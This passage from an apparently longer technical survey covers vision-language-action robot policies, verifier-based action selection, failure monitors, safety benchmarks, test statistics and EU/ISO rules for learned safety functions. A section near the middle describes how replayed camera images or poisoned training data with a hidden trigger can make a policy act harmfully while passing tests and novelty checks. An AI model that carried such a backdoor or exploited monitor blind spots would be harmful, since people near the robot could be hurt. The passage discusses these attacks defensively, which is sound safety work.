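The bound holds even if the score isn't valid, but selection helps only if the score is good enough for the number of candidates, $N$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with a flawed score, performance can fall once $N$ passes a certain point. On school-level maths problems, a language model's accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew. They propose a more cautious selection rule whose performance levels off instead of falling.

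They also show a limit on every selection rule. Suppose good actions make up a sixteenth of the base policy's samples, and the score has a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, every rule falls at least 0.025 × 4 = 0.1 short of always taking the good actions. The shortfall grows as good actions become rarer, so a policy that seldom proposes the high arc needs a more accurate score.

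A conformal threshold doesn't replace any of the assumptions below, because its false-alarm rate holds only for runs like the recorded ones. A barrier function avoids most of these assumptions but needs correct positions and a correct model of the robot's motion.

| Assumption | Failure when it is false | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations: the people who recorded the data rarely cause harm | The robot copies a bad habit, such as swinging a full mug, and a familiarity score ranks it first | $Np$ holds, but $p$ includes the demonstrators' own mistakes |
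| Faithful imitation in this state: the policy acts as they would | People pass a bottle on the left or the right, and the policy averages the two and hits it | $Np$ holds, but $p$ can be far above the demonstrators' rate |
| Unchanged dynamics: the same action has the same result | A gripper with smoother fingers drops the mug during a routine lift | A $p$ estimated before the change no longer applies |
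| Covered states: the data contain situations like this one | A glass stands in the low path, and the policy takes that path anyway | $p$ is unknown and may be close to 1 |
| A valid score: higher-ranked candidates are better | A verifier trained on task success prefers a fast grasp that spills the coffee | $Np$ holds, but the risk can rise almost to that limit |

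## What happens when the robot's surroundings or task change

An estimate of how often a base policy causes harm applies only to conditions like those where engineers measured it. When the surroundings or task change, a robot that executes only familiar actions can go wrong in four ways.

| Change | Example on the kitchen counter | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The scene looks new, but the right action is the same | Someone has painted the wall behind the counter | It stops when it could have carried on |
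| The scene looks familiar, but the right action is different | The usual mug is three times as heavy | It makes the usual movement and drops the mug, with no alarm |
| The right action is one that nobody demonstrated | A glass blocks the only path that people used | It rejects the detour around the glass |
| All the candidates share one mistake | Every sampled path runs into the glass | It picks one of several bad paths |

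A single change can cause several of these problems, as the glass does.

### Success rates after a change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such changes reduce task success by varying seven features of LIBERO's simulated tasks and testing ten VLAs. In *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a newer policy on the same benchmark, with RoboMonkey's verifier choosing among its candidate actions. They trained one version of the policy in the usual way and another with a method, described below, that makes the candidates more varied.

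| Change | Average drop, ten VLAs | π0's success | Newer policy with RoboMonkey | Same, with more varied candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 points | 15.8% | 56.5% | 62.5% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 points | 6.6% | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| Image noise | 40 points | 79.4% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| Object layout | 30 points | 70.4% | 82.7% | 88.1% |
| Lighting | 30 points | 79.6% | 93.2% | 96.7% |
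| Wording of the instruction | 25 points | 61.0% | 91.7% | 93.9% |
| Background | 23 points | 78.5% | 94.1% | 97.9% |

Without any change, π0 succeeded in 94.2% of runs. Changes in geometry reduced success the most. A new starting pose requires a different movement, and a new camera angle shifts every object in the image, whereas a new background doesn't alter the correct movement.

Newer policies differ in which changes they handle poorly. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the VLA ABot-M0 succeeded in 94% of runs with new backgrounds but only 61% with new starting poses. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96% of runs with new starting poses but 58% with new layouts.

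*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) reports an overall LIBERO-Plus score of 94.6% for its own VLA, the highest of the 15 policies it compares. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. *CogACT2* lists π0.5 at 84.4%, while *MambaAct* (2026) gives it 78.7% under a different training and evaluation protocol.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all do well on the standard LIBERO tasks. Their success rates fell almost to zero when objects changed places or the task changed, although π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks with moved objects.

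The best LIBERO-PRO average in Liang and colleagues' comparison is 63.2%, again for CogACT2, with π0.5 at 58.6%. Each average covers four types of change, so it can hide a serious weakness. A policy that scored 95% each with altered objects and reworded instructions would average 63% even if it scored only 31% each with new positions and new tasks.

### Alarms about harmless changes

A policy may barely depend on the part of the image that has changed. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera but left the wrist camera on, three VLAs still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. They conclude that the wrist camera's close view explains much of the models' resistance to new lighting. A novelty score computed from the main camera could therefore rise sharply after a change that hardly affects the robot's movements.

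Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, measured how often harmless changes cause needless interventions. Their monitor, CheckVLA, works while the robot executes a chunk:

1. A world model predicts what the cameras should show next, given the actions still to come.
2. A small network turns the mismatch between predictions and new images into a risk score.
3. If the score crosses a conformal threshold, the policy computes a new ending for the chunk.

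CheckVLA was tested in 1,440 simulated episodes with slight camera shake, brief obstructions, new backgrounds or small displacements that corrected themselves. Without intervention, 97.4% of the episodes succeeded. CheckVLA intervened needlessly in 6.5% of the episodes, compared with 4.8% when nothing had changed. Its interventions caused failure in 1.2% of the episodes that would otherwise have succeeded.

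This low rate depended on including harmless changes in the risk network's training data. When Liu and colleagues left them out, needless interventions rose to 14.8% and spoiled runs to 4.7%, while the monitor caught only about one percentage point more of the real disturbances in time. An operator who expects new lamps or repainted walls can therefore prevent many false alarms by recording successful runs with such changes and labelling them as harmless.

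### Familiar scenes in which the usual action fails

Suppose the gripper presses on each side of a mug with a force of 10 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.4. Friction can support $2 \times 0.4 \times 10 = 8$ newtons, enough to hold about 0.8 kilograms. The mugs in the demonstrations weighed 0.35 kilograms. A mug of the same shape that weighs 1 kilogram slips, although the scene and the movement look familiar. If wear on the gripper's pads lowers the coefficient to 0.15, the mugs from the demonstrations slip too.

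Scoring the observation and action cannot reveal either problem before the lift. The robot has to compare the result with its prediction, as CheckVLA does. Liu and colleagues disturbed simulated runs by pushing objects or the robot's base, shifting joints and moving objects. With a false-alarm target of 5%, CheckVLA detected 77.9% of the disturbances while a repair was still possible. A version whose world model did not receive the robot's actions detected 48.6%, because it couldn't distinguish expected changes from unexpected ones.

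Low uncertainty in a policy is not evidence that a run is going well. Liu and colleagues sorted undisturbed runs by the policy's uncertainty before each chunk of actions and by CheckVLA's risk score.

| Policy's uncertainty | CheckVLA's risk score | Share of runs | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 52% | 12% | 25.2% |
| High | Low | 14% | 18% | 10.2% |
| Low | High | 25% | 48% | 48.4% |
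| High | High | 9% | 45% | 16.2% |

Nearly three-quarters of the failures happened while the policy's uncertainty was low. CheckVLA gave a high risk score in about two-thirds of those cases, but in the rest neither the uncertainty nor the risk score gave a warning.

A new instruction can also make the usual action wrong. Fei and colleagues changed instructions to name a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the original object. With no instruction, one VLA did about as well on a group of tasks as it had with the original instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that robots made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, and reached for the usual spot even when the object was gone.

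In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six vision-language-action models (VLAs) almost always went to where the object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

π0.5 had not lost track of the object. When it processed the object's name, its attention to the object's new position was several times the average for the image. The instruction affects π0.5's actions by two routes: through the image features, which indicate where the named object is now, and directly. In a test with a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image lowered this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The direct route therefore pulls the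 arm towards the old position.

Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in the original scenes, where the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. Both routes lead to the same place in familiar scenes, so tests there would not have revealed the problem.

### When the right action is rare or absent in the data

If nobody demonstrated a path around the glass, the count for such a path in the data is close to zero. A rule that maximises the count then ranks every detour below the path that breaks the glass, and a strict threshold rejects the detours. A similar problem arises when a shield pushes the arm off the demonstrated paths.

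A familiarity rule can suppress the right action even when the policy sometimes samples it. Suppose each candidate independently has a 21% chance of heading for the moved object, π0.5's rate in the swap test, and otherwise heads for the old position. At least one of 16 candidates is then right about 98% of the time, so a good verifier could usually find a correct one. But candidates heading for the old position outnumber the others about 99% of the time, so choosing the densest group almost always fails. In practice, the 42 successes may come from only a few scenes, and all 16 candidates may be wrong in the others.

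Zhang and colleagues improved π0.5's actions by changing how it samples them. At each flow step they compute

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_{\text{image}} - b\,v_{\text{direct}},$$

where $v$ is the usual velocity and the other two terms are the changes in velocity caused by each route. They measure each term by blocking that route and subtracting the result from $v$. The constant $a$ strengthens the route through the image, and $b = 1$ removes the direct effect. With objects in new positions, the arm then reached the right object in 52.6% of runs, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Results on the original tasks stayed about the same. The gain came from making π0.5's usual response to the instruction less likely, which is the opposite of what a familiarity rule does.

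### Candidates that share a mistake

Fine-tuning tends to concentrate a policy on the most common demonstrated movement, so its candidates can be nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues measure this with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between candidates. On RoboCasa, 16 candidates from an ordinary policy had a correlation of about 0.91 and were worth only 1.09 distinct ones. Even a perfect choice among the 16 would have raised success only from 54.9% to 58.0%.

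Adding random noise to the actions makes them more varied but often worse. On RoboCasa without a verifier, the strongest noise that Zhao and colleagues tried reduced success to 39.8%. They therefore increase variety during training, with a method called Action Dynamic Sampling (ADS). At each training step, the policy generates eight extra chunks from different starting noise. ADS scores each one by its log density under the policy:

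$$\ell = \log p(z) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right) dt,$$

where $z$ is the starting noise, $x$ the partly finished chunk and $v$ the flow's velocity. The integral measures how much the flow spreads neighbouring paths apart on the way to the finished chunk. Training then draws the policy's output towards the extra chunks, giving those with higher scores more weight.

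The weights are essential. When all action chunks had equal weight, success on RoboCasa fell from 54.9% to 48.6%, because clumsy chunks counted as much as good ones. With ADS, success rose to 56.4%. The 16 candidates were then equivalent to 2.30 distinct ones, and always choosing the best of them would have raised success to 64.2%. Choosing with RoboMonkey's verifier gave 58.1%, so the verifier missed most of the available gain.

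The more varied candidate actions stayed close to the demonstrations. Among eight candidates on RoboCasa, the average distance from the demonstrated action rose slightly, from 0.091 to 0.102, but the closest candidate's distance fell from 0.085 to 0.032.

On LIBERO-Plus, ADS raised success with RoboMonkey's verifier from 77.6% to 81.3%. Most of this gain came from better training rather than better selection, since the retrained policy reached 79.4% without a verifier. The verifier added 1.9 points to the retrained policy and 1.1 points to the ordinary one. ADS helped least with new starting poses, where success rose by 1.5 points.

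### Adding variety only when the robot is failing

Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *RL²-VLA*, leave the VLA unchanged and train a small second policy by offline reinforcement learning. When SAFE, the failure detector described earlier, predicts a failure, the robot samples from a blend of the two:

$$v = w\,v_{\text{VLA}} + (1-w)\,v_{\text{RL}}.$$

The weight $w$ is random for each candidate and averages 0.5, so some candidates stay close to the VLA and others depart from it. A verifier then picks one. As long as SAFE predicts success, all the candidates come from the VLA.

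Tan and colleagues first compared the methods on logged states, assuming the best candidate was always chosen. Blending brought that candidate closer to the demonstrator's action in states where π0 had been far off, but moved it further away where π0 had been accurate. Part of this contrast is a statistical artefact, because the researchers selected the states by π0's error. A different method would therefore tend to look better on π0's worst states and worse on its best ones.

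Tests on complete tasks are more convincing. With unfamiliar, awkward instructions in a realistic simulator, π0.5 succeeded in 31.8% of runs when a verifier chose among candidates generated from reworded instructions. Blending all the time gave 33.8%, and blending only after a warning gave 42.7%. The standard deviations across three random seeds were 3.4, 1.7 and 2.3 points. Tan and colleagues tuned the warning threshold for each task with extra runs, which may have favoured blending only after a warning. On a physical arm, this method beat rewording alone by an average of 17.5 percentage points over four tasks.

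These results support staying close to the base policy only while it is working. However, the limit of $N$ times the base policy's rate of harm doesn't cover Tan and colleagues' blended candidates or Zhang and colleagues' corrected ones, because neither kind is an ordinary sample from that policy. With ADS, the limit still holds but applies to the retrained policy, so engineers would have to measure that policy's rate of harm. All three studies report task success or progress, but none reports collisions, so it is unknown whether the added variety makes accidents more or less common. An operator who uses these methods needs a shield that does not depend on familiarity.

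### Whether unusual inputs predict failure

Out-of-distribution detection measures whether an input differs from the training data, but an operator usually wants to know whether the robot will fail. Critics argue that detecting unusual inputs is not the same as predicting failure, however accurate the detector becomes.

ABot-M0 succeeded in 94% of runs with new backgrounds, so if a detector flagged every new background and operators read its alarms as predictions of failure, 94% of those alarms would be wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs have a new background and 12 of them fail, while 80 of the other 800 fail because the gripper is worn. A perfect detector of new backgrounds would flag 12 of the 92 failures and 188 of the 908 successes. Its AUROC would be 1 for detecting new backgrounds but 0.46 for predicting failure, which is slightly worse than chance.

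The main argument against predicting failure directly is that it requires examples of failure, which may be missing or too dangerous to collect. Tan and colleagues gathered 300 runs per task to train the SAFE failure detector in simulation. The detector did not work well on their physical arm, so they had to record new runs there. A novelty score needs only successful runs, which an operator already has on the first day of deployment.

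Failure detectors also depend on what their training data cover. When Liu and colleagues left one type of disturbance out of CheckVLA's training, the share of those disturbances it caught in time fell by about 8 percentage points. Monitors can also lose accuracy after deployment, and a verifier trained for one policy may fail with another. When an input is unusual, evidence from earlier tests, including the conformal threshold and the estimated rate of harm, may no longer apply. This uncertainty can justify slowing the robot near a person even if most unusual runs end well.

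A low novelty score does not mean the robot will succeed, because a heavy mug or a changed instruction can make it fail in a scene that looks familiar. A sensible approach is to start with a novelty score, record whether flagged and unflagged runs succeed, and add a failure detector once there are enough outcomes to train one.

### Tampered cameras and hidden triggers

An attacker can cause a robot to make a mistake without making it do anything unusual. Suppose someone replays camera images from before the glass was on the counter. The policy receives a familiar scene and outputs the familiar low path, and both score well for familiarity. The path is right for the counter in the images, but the real counter now has a glass on it. The same problem can occur by accident if a camera freezes.

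Someone who can alter the training data may teach a policy to behave normally except when a particular cue, called a hidden trigger, appears. Tests without the cue show nothing wrong. A novelty score fitted to the same data may rate both the cue and the harmful response as familiar, because the data contained both. The main protections are controlling who can change the data and fitting the score to recordings from a separate, trusted source.

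*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks camera images against the robot's joint readings and recent commands. It uses the readings and commands to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should move. If the joints turn but the picture stays still, the images are probably old. For smaller problems, the system tries to repair the images and checks the resulting actions before the robot executes them. If no fresh images arrive, it stops the arm.

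They tested it with π0 on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 simulated episodes for each condition:

| Disturbance | Success without ActFovea | Success with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern covering part of each image | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Commands drifting gradually off course | 83.1% | 90.1% |

When the cameras kept repeating an old frame, ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 episodes, after an average of two more small actions. Without the stopping rule, the arm made about 259 more actions. The success rate without any disturbance stayed at about 93%, so the checks rarely interfered with normal operation. A simpler rule, which paused the robot whenever the images were old, reduced success to zero when the images were only late.

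These tests all used disturbances that Yu and colleagues had designed the system to handle, and none involved an attacker who knew about the checks and tried to evade them. The checks would probably also miss a hidden trigger that causes a harmful movement, because the camera images and joint readings would both show the arm making that movement. Yu and colleagues state that stopping the arm does not guarantee that it avoids a collision. Stopping also carries the risks of any fallback that holds the arm still.

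## Testing the system and stating what the tests show

Suppose a tester has to decide whether the robot that carries a mug to a tray is ready for use. The tester puts the mug and a glass on the counter in 300 random arrangements and runs both the base policy alone and the complete system from each one. The complete system chooses among four candidates and has an alarm, a fallback and a shield. The safety rules forbid touching the glass, spilling coffee and pressing too hard on anything.

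The table shows invented results for both versions, and for a robot that always stops before it moves.

| Measure | Policy alone | Complete system | Always stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| Safety rate (runs that broke no rule) | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| Safe success rate | 60% | 73% | 0% |
| Unfinished runs (no success, no broken rule) | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Actions overridden | 0% | 9% | 100% |
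| False alarms, among runs that would have gone well | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Misses, among runs that would have failed | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Added delay per decision | 0 s | 0.2 s | 0 s |

A robot that always stops has a perfect safety rate, so a safety rate means little without the safe success rate. The safe success rate alone doesn't distinguish unfinished tasks from broken rules. The complete system finished the task safely in 73% of its runs, left it unfinished in 20%, and broke a rule in 7%. Its safe success rate would still have been 73% if it had broken a rule in all of the other 27%.

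*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark, sorts runs into four groups by whether they succeeded and whether they were safe. In its tests, weaker models failed more dangerously, so a tester can't assume that failed runs were harmless.

Measuring false alarms and misses requires a separate set of runs, preferably in simulation, in which the tester records the alarms but lets every run finish. The tester should report the longest decision delays as well as the average, because some systems, such as Bolla's filter, are slow only when the default action is unsafe.

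### Unsafe successes in current policies

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often current VLAs complete a task unsafely. They ran 24 policies on unchanged tasks from LIBERO or RoboCasa-365, a newer version of RoboCasa, and checked the recordings against eight rules. Six cover the same hazards as Bolla's tests: excessive contact force (three rules), displaced objects, tilting and self-contact. The other two limit how far a held object may slip down in the grip (2 centimetres) and the torque in each joint (87 newton-metres).

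A rule applies only where it makes sense. The tilt rule, for instance, does not apply when the robot has to put a bottle into a wine rack.

Fan and colleagues also score severity from 0 to 1. A run without a violation scores 0, and for most rules a run that reaches twice the limit scores 1. The table gives some of their results. The safe success rate is the task success rate minus the share of runs that succeeded unsafely.

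| Policy and benchmark | Task success | Safety rate | Safe success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 0.104 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.6% | 77.6% | 75.2% | 0.147 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 58.6% | 0.174 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 44.2% | 0.233 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, RoboCasa-365 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 23.1% | 0.255 |
| π0, RoboCasa-365 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 20.1% | 0.318 |

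Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of their LIBERO runs, and each broke a rule in 18% to 28% of those runs. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs were unsafe.

How policies rank depends on the measure. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has the highest task success rate of the nine policies on RoboCasa-365 but only the sixth-highest safety rate. It still has the highest safe success rate because it completes many more tasks than the others.

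Across both benchmarks, 58% of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. On LIBERO, excessive forces typically lasted a single control step and came with little warning. A tester therefore has to record forces at every step, and a monitor that runs once per action chunk will usually be too late to prevent the excessive ones.

The rates are less certain than the rankings. The simulator smooths out brief impacts, so its forces are approximate, and the rates depend on where Fan and colleagues set the limits. Multiplying the limits by factors between 0.5 and 2.5 left the policies' rankings mostly unchanged. On one task, taking an object out of a drawer, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the rule may not suit the task. The benchmark also leaves out people, heat and real liquids. In a small trial on a physical arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

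Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5. Both runs in each pair began from the same state, but only one was safe. Training π0.5 to prefer the safe run raised its safety rate from 85.0% to 90.8%, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The policy could therefore already do many of these tasks safely. However, Fan and colleagues labelled the runs after they had finished, whereas a robot selecting actions at run time has to choose before it moves.

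### Designing a fair comparison

The tester should fix every setting before the test, including the number of candidates, the alarm threshold and the safety rules, and should not use any of the test scenes to choose them. Some scenes should resemble the calibration runs, to check that the false-alarm rate meets its target. Others should differ in ways the robot is likely to encounter, such as new lamps or heavier mugs.

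Both versions should start from the same states. In the example, both succeeded safely in 165 arrangements and neither did in 66. In another 54, the complete system succeeded safely and the policy alone did not, while the reverse happened in 15. The gain is therefore $(54-15)/300$, or 13 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 5 points. If each version had run in its own 300 arrangements, the margin would have been about 7.5 points, and reducing it to 5 would have taken about 670 arrangements per version. As *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) explains, a scenario in which both versions have the same result adds nothing to the difference between them.

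Many published comparisons are too small. *RoboLab* (2026) notes that with 10 trials per task, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 points either way, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about single tasks. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Pairing trials reduces the number needed, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a figure of 57 matched pairs for a difference of 20 points, although the exact number depends on how often the two versions get different results. The same survey points out that for a claim about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of runs, so 300 runs with two new mugs test only two unfamiliar objects.

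A tester who checks the results after every run and stops once they look good will too often find a difference that isn't there. Sequential tests correct for this. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes one that assumes the new policy is no better than the old one and stops when the evidence against this is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a later method that needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test with the number of trials fixed in advance. It detected differences between policies sooner when it used partial progress on the task instead of only success or failure.

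The tester also has to find out which components produce the gain, by running several versions from the same starting states:

| Version | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Policy alone, one sample | The starting point |
| Random choice among the candidates, nothing else | The cost of the extra delay |
| Complete system, but with a random choice among the candidates | How much the score adds to the other components |
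| Complete system without the alarm and fallback | How much stopping adds |
| Complete system without the shield | How much the explicit rules add |
| Complete system | The result that users will get |

In Bolla's experiments, the fallback motions alone produced most of the safety gain, which a reader might otherwise have credited to ranking. If a learned verifier does no better than random choice, the within-state ranking test described earlier can help explain why.

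### How many runs a rare accident requires

The complete system never hit the glass in its 300 runs, but this doesn't show that it never will. If it hits the glass with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of $n$ runs without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

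For $n = 300$, the limit is 0.99%. The record therefore supports the claim "below about 1%" and nothing stronger.

| Runs without a collision | 95% upper limit on the collision rate | Testing time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 20 minutes |
| 300 | 0.99% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 50 hours |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 500 hours |

Testers need almost 30,000 runs without a collision to support a claim that the collision rate is below 1 in 10,000, which takes three weeks of testing day and night. If one collision occurs, they need about 47,400 runs in total.

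The runs must also be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous period of operation. Suppose the 300 runs came from ten arrangements, each repeated 30 times, and the robot did the same thing on every repeat. The tester would then have only ten independent results, and the upper limit would be 26%.

The count of runs restarts when the site or policy version changes, because $p$ applies to one combination of policy, settings and surroundings. Suppose an old version completed 30,000 runs without a collision and a new version has completed 100. If the new version hits the glass in 1% of runs, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision. Those 100 runs support only an upper limit of 3% on its collision rate, and adding the old runs would make the new version look safer than those runs can show.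 A robot that carries 50 mugs a day needs about 600 days to reach 30,000 runs, and its owner will probably have updated the policy before then.

Some evidence can remain valid after a policy update. For example, a stopping-distance calculation still holds if the brakes, load, speed limit and sensor accuracy are the same. This is a strong reason to base claims about rare, serious accidents on a shield or a checked stop, and to use test runs mainly to measure how well the robot does its job.

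### Whether a learned component can be a safety function

Industrial rules are strictest for safety functions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Braking when a person comes close fits this definition, unlike ranking candidate actions by likely task success. But if an operator lets the arm move faster near people whenever a verifier rates its path as safe, the verifier probably performs a safety function too.

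The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out how to design such functions in ISO 13849-1, whose latest edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023). The process has three main steps:

1. A risk assessment identifies where the machine depends on a safety function.
2. The designer determines which of five performance levels the function must reach, based on how much risk it has to reduce. A standard for the particular type of machine may set the level instead.
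3. The designer shows by analysis and testing that the function reaches that level.

An important quantity is the function's hourly rate of dangerous failures. It depends on the reliability of the parts, the structure of the hardware and software, how well the system detects its own faults, and other factors such as the design process.

A learned component fits this method poorly. A network can misjudge the distance to a glass even when every part of the computer works, so reliability data for the parts do not cover such mistakes. Testing alone is rarely practical either. By the arithmetic above, a function that may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours needs about 3 million hours of testing without a failure, or 340 years on one robot. The 2023 edition has a new clause on software, but none devoted to machine learning.

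The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, has no such clause either. Its latest edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers emergency and protective stops, monitored speed limits, limits on stopping time and distance, and keeping a safe distance from people. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1* (2025), the American National Standards Institute's page on the standard, lists consumer products and service robots in public places among the exclusions. The mug-carrying robot might fall under the standard in a factory canteen's kitchen, but not in a home. ISO also states that only an application can be validated as collaborative, meaning suitable for work alongside people, so an arm validated in one application must be validated again in another.

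European law allows learned safety functions, but the Machinery Regulation places those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" in a high-risk category. An independent body must assess products in that category, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. The legal guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) adds that manufacturers of self-evolving machinery must log safety-relevant decisions and keep human intervention possible.

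The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A monitor that refits itself after every run, like the one Jadhav and colleagues built, almost certainly qualifies. It is disputed whether a verifier that stays frozen after training does too. The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) reads the law as covering systems that learned only before deployment if their design lets them adapt their behaviour based on that learning. An official guide may settle the matter, but it will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November 2026 that the drafters had not yet fully approved the text on AI-based safety functions.

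In early December 2026, the older Machinery Directive still applies. The main dates are:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery leaves the direct scope of most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for new AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation to apply |

The change in July came from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is meant to spare manufacturers overlapping rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that, until the new requirements arrive, AI safety components in machinery will have no equivalent duties in areas such as data governance and quality management. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because the same law also postpones the AI Act's high-risk rules for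 other products to 2 August 2028. Independent assessment of self-evolving safety functions will also begin in January 2027.

Under the law, a software update to a machine counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. A planned policy update may therefore not count as a substantial modification, even though it restarts the count of test runs for statistical purposes.

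For now, the most practical design uses conventional parts for the safety functions, such as a monitored speed limit and a protective stop, and uses learned selection to reduce how often those functions are triggered. The risk assessment should then assume that the selection can fail at any time.

### Two claims about the mug-carrying robot

The invented test supports a claim like this:

The complete system with policy version 3 was tested in 300 new, randomly drawn arrangements of this counter. In 219 of them, it carried the mug to the tray without breaking a listed rule. The policy alone did so in 180 runs from the same starting states. The complete system broke a rule in 21 runs and left 60 unfinished. It never hit the glass, so, with 95% confidence, it would hit the glass in fewer than 1% of such runs.

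The same test does not support this one:

> The robot is safe in kitchens, because it only repeats what careful people showed it and has never hit a glass.

The tester used one counter rather than a range of kitchens, and no one was nearby during any run. Calling the system "safe" also ignores the 21 runs that broke a rule. Resemblance to the demonstrations is a reason to expect safety only if the assumptions listed earlier hold, and the claim omits them. Even on the tested counter, the results are consistent with a collision rate just under 1%, which at 50 mugs a day would mean a collision about every two days.
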